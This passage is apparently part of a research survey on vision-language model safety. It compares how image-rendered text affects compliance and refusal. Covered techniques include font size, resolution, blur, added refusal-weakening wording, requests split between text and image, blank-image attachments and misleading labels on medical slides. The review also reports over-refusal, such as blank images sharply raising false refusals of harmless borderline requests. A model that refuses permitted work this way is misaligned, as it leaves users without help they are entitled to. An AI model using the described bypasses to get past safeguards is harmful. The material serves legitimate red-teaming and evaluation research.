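| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, Mistral | −0.90 | −0.59 | −0.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, Qwen3-VL | −0.93 | −0.69 | −0.59 |

Removing the 6-pixel point weakens seven of the eight correlations and nearly eliminates Claude's with one embedding model. The distance clearly separates barely legible text from legible text, but among sizes of 10 pixels and larger, a smaller distance no longer goes with more compliance for GPT-4o or Claude. Claude's correlation of +0.80 comes mostly from its peak at 10 pixels.

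Across the transformations, the correlations ranged from −0.63 to −0.99. These are also based on few data points, and the order of the distances does not always match the order of the effects on compliance. The JinaCLIP distance from the original text is larger for moderate blur than for a 30-degree rotation, although rotation lowered compliance much more for Claude, Mistral and Qwen3-VL. The distance is also smaller for noisy images than for clean ones.

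The correlations compare averages for each condition, so they do not show which individual requests a model will help with. At 20 pixels, the group of requests with the smallest average JinaCLIP distance (1.07) produced no harmful answers from GPT-4o. The group of 125 requests had a larger distance (1.12) and a compliance rate of 38.4%.

In their blog post, the researchers suggest using the distance to flag risky images with little computation. A filter would need the correct text of each image to calculate the distance. In practice, it would have to extract that text with OCR first, and it could then check the text directly. The distance may still be useful as a sign of legibility, but it doesn't directly measure whether a model will refuse.

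### When smaller text increased compliance

Song and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the same Claude model. They printed requests in 9-point Helvetica and varied the resolution from 15 to 300 DPI. The font size in pixels is

pixels = points × DPI ÷ 72

so 60 DPI gives 7.5-pixel text. The table shows the resolution at which each model complied most often, converted to pixels, and the share of characters it copied correctly there.

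| Model | Typed | Highest rate with images | Font size at the peak | Characters copied correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 42.9% | 7.5 pixels | 92.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0% | 40.8% | 7.5 pixels | 91.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 32.5% | 7.5 pixels | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4% | 67.4% | 5.6 pixels | 96.5% |
| GLM-4.5V | 29.2% | 66.7% | 11.3 pixels | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 57.5% | 18.8 pixels | 98.1% |

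In Balakrishnan and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped with 46.6% of the typed requests but 10.5% of the requests shown in 8-pixel text. The pattern was reversed in this test, where it helped with none of the typed requests and 42.9% of the requests shown in 7.5-pixel text.

Song and colleagues cropped each image to the text, while Balakrishnan and colleagues always used a canvas of 1024 by 1024 pixels. To test the effect of image size, Song and colleagues added blank space around the low-resolution text until the images were as large as the high-resolution ones. Compliance stayed about the same for Qwen3-VL (67.4% before and 69.4% after) and fell slightly for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 (from 47.1% to 42.1%). Canvas size is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement between the studies.

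The requests are a more likely explanation. Song and colleagues added a standard wording meant to weaken refusals, and most of the effect depends on it:

| Model and wording | High resolution | Resolution at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, plain request | 3.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, added wording | 35.1% | 67.4% |
| Doubao, plain request | 3.5% | 9.2% |
| Doubao, added wording | 5.2% | 47.1% |

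Lower resolution still increased compliance with plain requests, but by only 6 to 9 points. Baseline compliance with typed requests also differed. Claude refused all of Song and colleagues' typed requests, so its compliance rate could only rise. The typed requests from *SALAD-Bench* were much more effective, so compliance had room to fall.

Song and colleagues' results make the calculation of reading rates less certain. If a model complies more often with small text that it can still read, its compliance rate falls proportionally less than its reading rate as text shrinks. In that case, Claude could have read even less than 7% of the 6-pixel requests.

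The studies also disagree about blur. Song and colleagues report that blurring 300-DPI text raised compliance from 3.5% to 46.9% for Doubao and from 8.1% to 64.9% for Qwen3-VL. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' study, heavy blur lowered every model's compliance rate, even though the blur relative to letter size was within the range Song and colleagues used.

The starting rates in this comparison call for caution. Doubao's 3.5% equals its rate for plain requests, and Qwen3-VL's 8.1% is far below the 35.1% reported elsewhere for high-resolution images with the added wording. If the clean and blurred images had different wording, part of the rise came from the wording. With a starting rate of 35.1% for Qwen3-VL, blur would still have raised the rate, but noise would have lowered it to 12.9%.

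### Newer models, fonts and scripts

OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since these experiments, so the percentages may be out of date. The percentages also depend heavily on the requests. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), ten models refused between 61% and 100% of harmful texts shown in images alongside a neutral question.

Liu and colleagues' study of harmless planted commands includes newer models. All six models obeyed fewer commands to add a marker or change the answer's format when the commands were in images than in typed documents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite added the marker in 94.0% of cases with typed documents and 47.3% with images, while Claude Haiku 5.5 added it in 2.5% and 0%. The lower compliance with rendered text is therefore not limited to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although a model may treat commands in an untrusted document differently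 from a user's harmful request.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of letter size only on Qwen3-VL-8B. When they increased the font size setting from 20 to 32, the model obeyed a command to replace its answer over 25 percentage points more often. Widening the page image from 704 to 1280 pixels had a similar effect. At the smallest font and width, the model also scored lower on ordinary questions about the documents (42.2, compared with 48.7 in the default setting), so it probably obeyed the command less often partly because it read the text less accurately.

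Fonts and handwriting have received less attention, and Balakrishnan and colleagues list handwriting and other fonts as untested. *VISTA-Bench* compared four fonts, but with harmless questions. Song and colleagues tested Doubao with what they call adversarial typography at 300 DPI and measured a 3.8% compliance rate, close to its rate with ordinary print.

Song and colleagues repeated their resolution test with Chinese requests. In the three models they tested, compliance was 21 to 54 points higher at reduced resolution than at 300 DPI. The variations in *DUAL-Bench* (2025) include Urdu, Arabic and Chinese scripts, small fonts and rotation.

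Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, translated harmful requests into 11 languages besides English and put the key phrases into images. The open model PALO gave unsafe answers for up to 35% of the English images, but only 0–4% of those in Bengali, Hindi and Urdu. It also refused almost none of the requests in non-English scripts. Instead, it often described scenes that did not exist or wrote incoherent text, so it had apparently not understood the requests. Malik and colleagues call this "safety-by-failure".

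Unfamiliar letters may be only part of the problem. PALO also gave few unsafe answers to typed requests in Bengali (6%) and Urdu (4%), compared with 24% to 33% in languages it handled better. Switching languages changes the script, the vocabulary and the amount of safety training at once.

Qwen3-VL gave unsafe answers to 5% to 16% of the images and refused 4% to 21%, with no collapse in non-English scripts. Malik and colleagues conclude that it reads the harmful words and refuses because of them. The refusals support this for some images. But the highest unsafe and refusal rates add up to only 37%, so at least 63% of the responses were neither unsafe nor refusals. Without transcriptions, there is no way to tell how many of those came from images the model misread.

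## Experiments on unnecessary refusal

The experiments in the previous section counted harmful answers, but safeguards can also fail by blocking harmless requests. Two studies test how images affect these refusals. *DUAL-Bench* asks models to describe images of harmful sentences, a task they can complete without doing what the sentences ask. In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (September 2026), Zhang and colleagues keep the request as text and attach a blank image, so the image itself gives no reason to refuse.

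### Describing a picture of harmful text

Every model in *DUAL-Bench* gets the same typed request, "Describe the image," with an image of one sentence in black print. Half of the images show a harmful request, and the other half show a harmless version of each one, made by a language model that replaced the dangerous words and kept the sentence structure. For example, a request for a weapon recipe becomes a request for a lasagna recipe.

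The benchmark has 1,200 harmful sentences in 12 categories, including violent crime, privacy and self-harm, and 1,200 twins. Each sentence appears in an original image and in five changed ones:

- over a photograph
- over a background of random noise
- slightly rotated
- in a smaller font
- translated into Chinese

This gives 14,400 images. The researchers tested 18 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and Meta.

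Some of the "harmful" sentences are mild. One published example only asks for a stock that will make the user rich. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the sentences, and the guard classifier Llama Guard 4 checked them.

Three language models sorted the responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which avoid the request and offer something else. The refusal rate counts both kinds of refusal:

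refusal rate = (direct refusals + indirect refusals) ÷ all images

The researchers' preferred response to harmful text is a safe completion, which describes the image and also warns about the harmful content:

safe completion rate = safe completions ÷ images with harmful text

The two rates overlap because the benchmark identifies safe completions among the indirect refusals. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the rate of refusals that did not describe the image.

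| Model | Refusal rate, harmless text | Refusal rate, harmful text | Safe completions | Refusals without a description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 70.4% | 0.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7% | 70.3% | 0.7% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.3% | 20.1% | 5.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 0.1% | 14.5% | 12.9% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 13.9% | 3.2% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | 8.8% | 0.3% | 8.5% |
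| GPT-5 | 0% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 0.1% |

GPT-4.1 described nearly all of the harmless images and refused 70% of the harmful ones. The two sets had similar sentences in the same print, so poor reading cannot explain the difference. GPT-4.1 must have recognized at least some of the harmful words.

GPT-5-Nano's higher refusal rate compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash is misleading because most of its "refusals" were safe completions. It withheld a description from only 1.6% of the harmful images, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 8.5%.

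Llama 4 Scout is the only model with a substantial refusal rate on harmless text. The benchmark counts any failure to describe a harmless image as a refusal, so these were probably not real refusals. The paper attributes the failures to poor text extraction in one place, and elsewhere mainly to the model obeying the sentence instead of describing it. The second explanation requires the model to have read the sentence.

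Across the models, sentences about child sexual exploitation and self-harm led to the most refusals. The GPT-5 family refused 25% of the images about self-harm and almost none of those about privacy.

### Changing the background, font or language

Most of the five changes raised refusal rates for harmful text by 5 to 12 percentage points. A noise background raised GPT-4.1's rate from 70% to 82%. Refusal rates for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-Mini varied by more than 25 points across the changes, while those for the GPT-5 and Gemini families varied by less than 5 points on average.

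The researchers suggest that training on noisy attack images may have made GPT-4.1 too sensitive to noise, but they did not test this. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' study, noise hardly changed harmful compliance in any of the four models. That study tested different models and asked them to follow the text, so the results do not conflict.

*DUAL-Bench* concludes that models with high refusal rates tend to have less stable safeguards. This pattern arises partly because change is measured in percentage points. GPT-5 refuses 2.8% of the harmful images, so its rate can fall by at most 2.8 points, and even a large relative increase looks small in points.

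Odds allow a fairer comparison. The odds of refusal are the number of refusals divided by the number of other responses. With a noise background, GPT-4.1's odds rose from 70 ÷ 30 = 2.3 to 82 ÷ 18 = 4.6, so they roughly doubled. The same doubling would have much smaller effects on models that rarely refuse:

| Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after the odds double | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (GPT-4.1) | 82% | +12 points |
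| 8.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 16% | +7 points |
| 2.8% (GPT-5) | 5% | +3 points |

GPT-5 could therefore be as sensitive to noise as GPT-4.1 and still appear stable. This is less likely for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although an average over several models and changes can hide a 7-point rise in one of them.

A low refusal rate does not guarantee stability either. GPT-5-Nano refused about 14% of the harmful sentences in English and 38% in Chinese. It could probably read the Chinese, since in a preliminary test it scored 0.98 on harmless sentences in English and 0.99 in Chinese. But that test also found almost no drop for harmful Chinese sentences, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

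The researchers chose these five changes because they interfered least with reading in the preliminary test. They rejected mirrored text, for example, which reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score on harmless images from 0.99 to 0.15. But the smaller font was still a problem for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Gemini 2.5 Pro, preliminary test | Original | Smaller font |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | 0.92 | 0.72 |
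| Harmful text | 0.70 | 0.34 |

The fall of 0.20 on harmless text can't come from caution about harmful words. If small print alone also accounted for 0.20 of the 0.36 fall on harmful text, only the remaining 0.16 would reflect refusal. This is a rough estimate, but without the matching harmless texts, a reader might have mistaken the whole 0.36 for a safety effect.

### Does a description need a warning?

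GPT-5 gave a direct answer to 97% of the harmful images. *DUAL-Bench* is inconsistent about whether this is good. It treats a higher direct answer rate as better because the model did not refuse a harmless task, but it also defines a direct answer to harmful text as unsafe content without a disclaimer, which lowers the safe completion rate.

The paper gives arguments for and against repeating harmful text from an image. Repeating it spreads it into the chat, and some sentences are distressing to read. But users may have good reasons to ask what a picture says. Someone may be trying to help a friend who posted an image about self-harm, and a refusal would leave them without help. The researchers see a description with a warning as a compromise, and they let developers choose a different balance for uses such as legal work or childhood education.

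The term "safe completion" comes from OpenAI, which uses it more broadly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a model for being as helpful as possible within safety limits and penalizes unsafe answers according to their severity. The reward depends on the answer, not on the apparent intent of the request. Other researchers use the term for a refusal with an explanation and a safer alternative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is designed to produce such answers without lowering the model's refusal rate.

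OpenAI used this training for GPT-5, which has a safe completion rate of only 2.2% in *DUAL-Bench*. Under OpenAI's definition, a plain description of the image could be a good answer. The pictures contain short requests without operational details, so a description gives the user little new information. In most cases, then, a missing warning is weak evidence of a safeguard failure. A warning or an offer of support matters more when the text suggests someone is in danger.

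The benchmark probably undercounts safe completions. The judges first classify each response as a direct answer or a refusal, and only indirect refusals go on to a second check. A full description followed by a short warning would probably count as a direct answer and skip this check. In the second check, the judges assess only whether the response describes the image, not whether it includes a warning. The three judges agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement), but they all followed the same instructions.

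The labels also have no category for responses that obey the harmful sentence instead of describing it. In one example, the researchers report that GPT-5 gave a "direct answer" to an image requesting sexual content, and they call the output unsafe. A direct answer rate does not distinguish unsafe responses like this one from harmless descriptions of the lettering.

Five people achieved a safe completion rate of 100% on 120 images, but the paper says both that they described the images and that they judged whether a model had described them, so this human baseline doesn't show what a good answer looks like.

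*DUAL-Bench* says that models should refuse to transcribe harmful text, because a transcription can't leave any of it out. A model trained to follow this rule would be harder to study, since researchers use transcriptions to check whether a model can read a harmful request. They would have to rely more on harmless twins of those requests.

### Refusals after attaching a blank image

Every request in *DUAL-Bench* includes an image, so the benchmark can't be used to test whether the presence of an image affects refusal. Zhang and colleagues isolated this effect by sending each typed request once without an image and once with a plain white canvas. The canvas was the same file every time, so it carried no information about any particular request. The setup had no separate safety filter, although the companies that host some of the models may run their own.

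The researchers used three sets of 100 harmless requests. The first contains ordinary instructions. The second comes from OR-Bench, a test of unnecessary refusal, and contains requests that sound dangerous. The third covers the same topics as a set of harmful requests. The table shows refusal rates without and with the canvas.

| Model | Ordinary requests | Borderline requests | Harmless requests on harmful topics |
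|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 3% → 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 4% → 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 11% → 18% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused five times as many borderline requests when they came with a blank image. The image hardly affected refusals of ordinary requests, except on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A blank image therefore seems to lower the level of apparent danger at which a model refuses, rather than making it refuse everything more often.

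The first 100 borderline requests covered only deception and harassment, so the researchers repeated the test with 300 requests from ten categories. Refusal rates rose at least as much as in the first test, by 52 percentage points for Claude, 36 for GPT-4o-mini and 35 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Claude's refusal rate for harmless requests about deception rose from 7% to 87%.

Language models judged whether answers were refusals, and a judge might treat answers differently when the tested model has seen an image. A second judge from another company found similar increases of 57, 34 and 35 points. When checked against human labels from a related experiment, the judge overcounted refusals by about 4 points more with images than without (95% confidence interval −8 to 16). A 16-point error would explain much of the smallest effect, but not a 50-point rise.

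### Color, size and content

The models may have learned in training that people who attach images ask for harmful help more often, which would make this caution reasonable. The study did not measure how often that happens. But if the models were responding only to the presence of an image, an empty black picture should have the same effect as an empty white one.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 percentage points more often with a black canvas than with a white one of the same size. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, refused about half of the borderline requests even without an image. Canvas size affected its refusal rate, but color made little difference. The table shows how much each canvas raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate, in percentage points.

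| Canvas color | 256 × 256 pixels | 512 × 512 | 1024 × 1024 | 1536 × 1536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | +23 | +26 | +31 | +36 |
| Gray | +20 | +33 | +36 | +39 |
| Black | +23 | +26 | +33 | +35 |

Larger canvases produce more visual tokens, so the model might refuse more just because the input is longer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues added neutral typed sentences with about the same number of tokens. The refusal rate stayed at 54% with the longest filler but rose to 86% with a canvas that had an equal number of tokens.

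Attaching any of ten test images raised GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate by 25 to 33 points, regardless of the image's size, color or content. The other two models that reacted to the canvas responded differently depending on the image's content. Another test compared pictures of a harmless caption, such as a description of a mountain landscape, with blank images of the same size.

| Model | Refusal rate, blank image | Refusal rate, three different captions |
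|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 76%, 73%, 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 38% | 62%, 71%, 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43% | 43%, 43%, 46% |

Captions unrelated to the requests raised refusal by 20 to 26 points on Claude and 19 to 33 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Line drawings without words had a similar effect, so the models were probably reacting to visible content in general rather than to text.

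Telling Claude to ignore the image because it was a placeholder lowered its refusal rate on borderline requests only slightly, from 64% to 52%. The same instruction raised refusal from about 14% to 47% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not reacted to the canvas. The wording caused much of this increase. Even with no image, telling Gemini that any attached file was a placeholder and that it should respond to the text raised its refusal rate from 14% to 40%.

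### Models that react differently

Some open models did not clearly become more cautious. The canvas barely changed how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused borderline requests (38% and 37%), and InternVL3-8B's rise from 48% to 55% could be chance. But the refusal rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, which the researchers ran on their own computers without a moderation layer, rose from 51% to 83%, so a company's hidden filter cannot be the only cause of the effect, though it may contribute on the hosted models.

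Comparing released models does not show whether safety training caused the effect. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B are from successive generations of one family, but they differ in their vision encoders and training data as well as their safety training.

On two older open models, a blank image weakened the safeguards. The table shows harmful compliance without and with the canvas.

| Model | Typed request | With a blank image |
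|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 13% |
| Pixtral-12B | 48% | 81% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37% | 76% |

On Pixtral-12B, 37 requests changed from a safe response to a harmful one and only 4 changed the other way. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, all 39 changes were from safe to harmful. With the canvas attached, answers that had begun with a warning sometimes omitted it and began with the harmful content.

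Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, had already found signs of this in two older open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4. Adding an image to a harmful request shifted the models' internal activity toward the pattern they showed for harmless typed requests. The study also used blank images as a control. Its results are the opposite of those for the hosted models. This is probably a real difference between models, since Zhang and colleagues observed effects in both directions with the same method.

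The direction of the canvas's effect can even vary within one model. Qwen3-VL-8B complied with only 2% of the harmful OR-Bench requests, so the canvas could hardly lower that rate. The model was therefore tested on requests from another benchmark in four formats. The canvas lowered harmful compliance from 17% to 7% for plainly worded requests but raised it from 63% to 73% for one of the other formats, although that rise could be due to chance.

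### False refusals against prevented harm

The canvas blocked some harmful answers and many harmless ones on the three hosted models that reacted. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with a false refusal, and on how common harmful requests are.

Let π be the share of requests that are harmful. Among *N* requests, attaching a canvas causes *N* × (1 − π) × Δ_harmless extra false refusals, where Δ_harmless is the rise in the refusal rate for harmless requests. It prevents *N* × π × Δ_harmful harmful answers, where Δ_harmful is the fall in harmful compliance. The trade breaks even when one harmful answer is *k* times as bad as one false refusal:

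*k* = ((1 − π) ÷ π) × (Δ_harmless ÷ Δ_harmful)

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Δ_harmless is 51 points and Δ_harmful is 18. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, the canvas prevents 18 harmful answers and causes 5,049 false refusals (51% × 9,900), or about 280 for each harmful answer it prevents.

| Model | Extra false refusals per 100 borderline requests | Harmful answers prevented per 100 harmful requests | Break-even *k* if 1% of requests are harmful |
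|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 18 | 280 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23 | 6 | 380 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 5 | 670 |

If 10% of requests were harmful, Claude's figure would fall from 280 to 26. The share of harmful requests therefore matters more than the differences between the models, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure that share.

The figures in the table also assume that every harmless request is borderline. Most are not in ordinary use, and the canvas barely affected Claude's answers to ordinary requests. If only a tenth of the harmless requests were borderline and the rest were unaffected, the canvas would cause about 505 false refusals in the example, and *k* would be 28. The formula is most useful when π is the share of harmful requests among those that sound dangerous.

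The value for GPT-4o-mini is especially uncertain because it is based on five prevented answers, a change that is not statistically significant. No single value of *k* fits every case, because harmful answers range from mildly bad advice to serious help with violence.

### Blank-image controls in studies of rendered text

Balakrishnan and colleagues had no blank-image control, so some of their gap between typed and rendered requests may come from attaching an image.

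On some models, harmless captions raised refusal more than blank images did, so an image of an unrelated sentence is another useful control. The percentages below are invented.

| Condition | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Typed request | 40% |
| Typed request with a blank image | 25% |
| Typed request with an image of an unrelated sentence | 20% |
| Request in the image | 10% |

The controls suggest that 15 points of the 30-point fall come from attaching any image, 5 from having a sentence in it, and 10 from moving the request itself into the picture. With only the first and last conditions, a researcher would attribute the whole fall to rendering. This breakdown assumes that attaching an image has the same effect wherever the request appears, which may not be true. The 10 points can also include reading failures, so the researcher still needs transcriptions.

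All the images should have the same size and background color. Researchers cannot use Zhang and colleagues' figures for one model to correct another study, because the effect varies so much between models and types of request.

Comparisons between font sizes are less vulnerable to this problem. Balakrishnan and colleagues put all their rendered requests on canvases of the same size, so the presence of an image cannot explain why compliance was so low at 6 pixels.

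A blank-image control might make older open models appear less vulnerable to words in images. Adding a blank image doubled LLaVA-1.5-7B's compliance with typed requests, so the presence of an image, rather than the words in it, may have caused some of the harmful answers LLaVA-1.5 gave in Ren and colleagues' FigStep test.

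## Benchmarks of layout: text alone, on posters and memes, and over photographs

Most experiments so far put one request on an otherwise empty page. On posters, memes and photographs, words appear alongside pictures and other text. This surrounding content can change a model's response even when every letter is clear.

A model may read some of the words in an image and skip others, and it can't follow a line it skips or refuse because of it. When İncidelen and colleagues asked six models to transcribe all the text in their images of two overlapping texts, five returned about one text per image.

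Layout also suggests what the words are for. "Close the window" is a request when a user types it, but part of the scene when it's on a notice in a photographed office. The picture can change the meaning too. A remark about wondering what falling feels like sounds harmless with a photo of a skydiver, but with a photo of a rooftop it may suggest that the writer is thinking about suicide.

### Splitting a request between text and image

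*Text2VLM* takes typed safety tests, replaces the words that make each request harmful with numbered gaps, and puts those words in an image as a numbered list. Neither the text nor the image contains the whole request, so a model has to read the list and fill in the gaps.

The researchers tested two sizes each of the open models LLaVA-1.6 and VILA-1.5. The harmful requests came from four datasets on cyberattacks, misuse of code interpreters, hate speech and medical harm. A fifth dataset, MT-Bench, provided harmless questions as a control.

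All four models refused less often after the conversion. Refusal rates fell particularly sharply for medical requests, which the models had often refused in typed form. The models had refused few typed requests about cyberattacks and hate speech, so those rates could not fall much.

Understanding also fell, even on MT-Bench, where it had been nearly perfect with typed text. MT-Bench's questions are harmless, so caution about harmful content can't explain that drop. The models may have misread the list, or read it correctly and failed to put the words back in place. Asking them to copy the list would show which happened.

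People checked 80 converted requests, 20 from each harmful dataset. In 75, everything the program had moved into the image belonged there, but in 20 of the 80 it had left at least one harmful phrase in the typed text. Those phrases probably made the requests easier to recognize as harmful, so a complete conversion might have lowered refusals further.

The wording of some requests also changed, because a language model first shortened any prompt of more than 200 characters. The reviewers rated 73 of the 80 results good or great, but one published example reduces a series of hateful statements to a brief summary of their themes. If a model refuses the original and answers the summary, the milder wording could be the reason.

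The length of the phrases also affects legibility. A list with a few long phrases produces an image with unusual proportions, and some models stretch or crop such images before reading them. For example, squeezing a 1600 by 200 pixel image into a 336 by 336 square would reduce the letters to about a fifth of their width and make them taller. Requests with long phrases may therefore be harder to read than those with short ones, regardless of what they ask for.

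### When the danger depends on the picture

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) paired 8,187 real photographs with typed queries. Annotators labeled the photo, the query and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" covers material that refers to a harmful subject without promoting harm, such as a history lesson about a war. Of the 27 possible patterns of three labels, 17 occurred.

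The researchers asked 17 models to label the pairs. Accuracy was above 90% when the photo or query alone gave a clear signal. It fell to between 20% and 55% when a safe photo and a safe query became unsafe together, as in the rooftop example. Random guessing among the three labels would score 33%.

This last group has only about 42 samples, judging by the 126 pairs of annotations listed in the paper's agreement statistics (three annotators per sample make three pairs). At that size, an accuracy of 40% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

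Over the whole dataset, models were also less accurate with the combination than with either part alone:

| Model | Photo alone | Query alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.2% | 80.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 67.6% | 80.8% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o | 71.8% | 79.0% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2% | 60.3% | 49.4% |

Few of these errors can come from misread letters, because the queries were typed. Some photos contain words that matter, such as an email in one example, but *VLSU* mainly tests whether a model understands a scene.

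In 34% of the errors on photo-query combinations, the model had labeled the photo and the query correctly when each was given alone. Palaskar and colleagues conclude that these failures come from combining the two and not from a weak vision encoder. But a correct label does not prove that the model detected the important detail. A model that detects only "a building" in the rooftop photo will correctly label it safe and still miss the danger.

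Some of the other 66% of errors were also not failures of perception. The model misjudged only the typed query in some cases, and in others it may have recognized everything in the photo but disagreed with the annotators about where the "borderline" category ends.

The researchers also told models to describe the photo and summarize the query before choosing a label. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.3% to 56.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 65.4% to 64.1%. Missed details in the photos may therefore explain some of GPT-4o's errors, but probably not many of Gemini's. A stronger test would replace each photo with an accurate typed description. If accuracy stayed low, perception could not be the main problem.

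Labeling a pair is also a different task from answering it. In a separate test, Gemini 1.5 refused 90.8% of the unsafe pairs when told to be harmless and 53.9% when told to be helpful. Its refusal rate for borderline pairs fell from 62.4% to 10.4%. Two studies of layout could easily disagree just because they gave the models different instructions.

### Words next to objects

A word can also conflict with the picture. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026), in *SCAM*, photographed everyday objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". The dataset has 1,162 photos of 660 kinds of object, with 206 different words or short phrases on the notes.

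Each photo has two edited copies. In one, a note-colored patch hides the word. In the other, the same word appears in Roboto, a plain digital font. The object and background stay the same, so differences between the copies come from the word and its lettering.

The researchers asked 12 VLMs what the image showed and offered two answers, the object and the word on the note. The table gives the share of correct answers for eight of the models.

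| Model | No word | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |

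Across the 12 models, average accuracy was 72% with handwriting and 74% with the digital font. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that researchers can use digital text in place of handwriting.

That works better for averages than for individual photos. Handwriting misled the average model on 325 photos, and the digital word also misled it on 201 of those, or 62%. If the two effects were unrelated, the overlap would be about 26%. The result also covers only short words on a note, and a full page of handwriting gives a model many more chances to misread.

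The word usually misled larger language models less often. The three LLaVA-1.6 models use the same vision encoder, so the 34B model's advantage most likely comes from its language model. But size doesn't explain all the results, since the 13B model did no better than the 7B one, and the 90B Llama model did worse than the 34B LLaVA.

Westerhoff and colleagues also tested 99 models that only match images to labels, such as CLIP, whose vision encoder LLaVA uses. The models' accuracy fell as the note took up more of the image. Handwritten notes lowered accuracy by 26 points on average and notes in the digital font by 36, so for these models digital text was not an exact substitute for handwriting.

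*SCAM* measures misclassification. None of its questions calls for a refusal, and the word on the note is a wrong answer rather than a harmful request. Poor reading would improve a model's score, because a model that could not read "taxi" would not be misled by it.

### Labels on medical images

Labels can have a much stronger effect when the picture is hard to interpret. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues showed microscope slides of tumors to three models from 2024. Pathologists often write on such slides. In a survey of five German institutions, 18% of slides had pen marks, and about two-thirds of those had readable text.

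On three diagnostic tasks, a misleading handwritten label reduced every model's accuracy to 0%. Relying on a label can be reasonable, since a pathologist's note is usually right. The researchers therefore also tested a less informative cue, the logo of an invented "National Prostate Cancer Center" or "National Ovarian Cancer Center". The models had to choose among five types of cancer.

| Model | No logo | Logo matches the cancer | Logo names the other cancer |
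|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 30% | 90% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 90% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 100% | 0% |

Telling the models to look only at the tissue and ignore labels and watermarks did not help significantly. With misleading text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy across all tasks rose from 2.8% to 6.5%, and GPT-4o's stayed at 0%.

GPT-4o resisted nearly all the sticky notes in *SCAM* but none of the misleading logos on tissue images. This is probably because it easily recognizes everyday objects such as a clock, but was unsure about the tissue even without a logo. If so, tests with everyday objects underestimate how much text can mislead a model when the picture is hard to recognize.

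Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026), in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, found a similar effect in radiology. They tested ten models on detecting tumors in 600 brain MRI studies. With clean images, the median model correctly identified 59% of the tumor-free studies as tumor-free. When the image contained a visible radiology report, no model correctly identified any of them. When the added text was too faint for people to notice, a warning in the prompt lowered the median false-positive rate only from 84% to 67%.

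### Memes compared with plain rendered text

A meme combines a picture with a short caption, and its message often depends on both. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025), a study of harmful-meme detection, found that the caption alone is often not enough to tell whether a meme is harmful. A filter that extracts the caption with OCR and checks only that text would therefore miss some harmful memes, even if the OCR made no errors.

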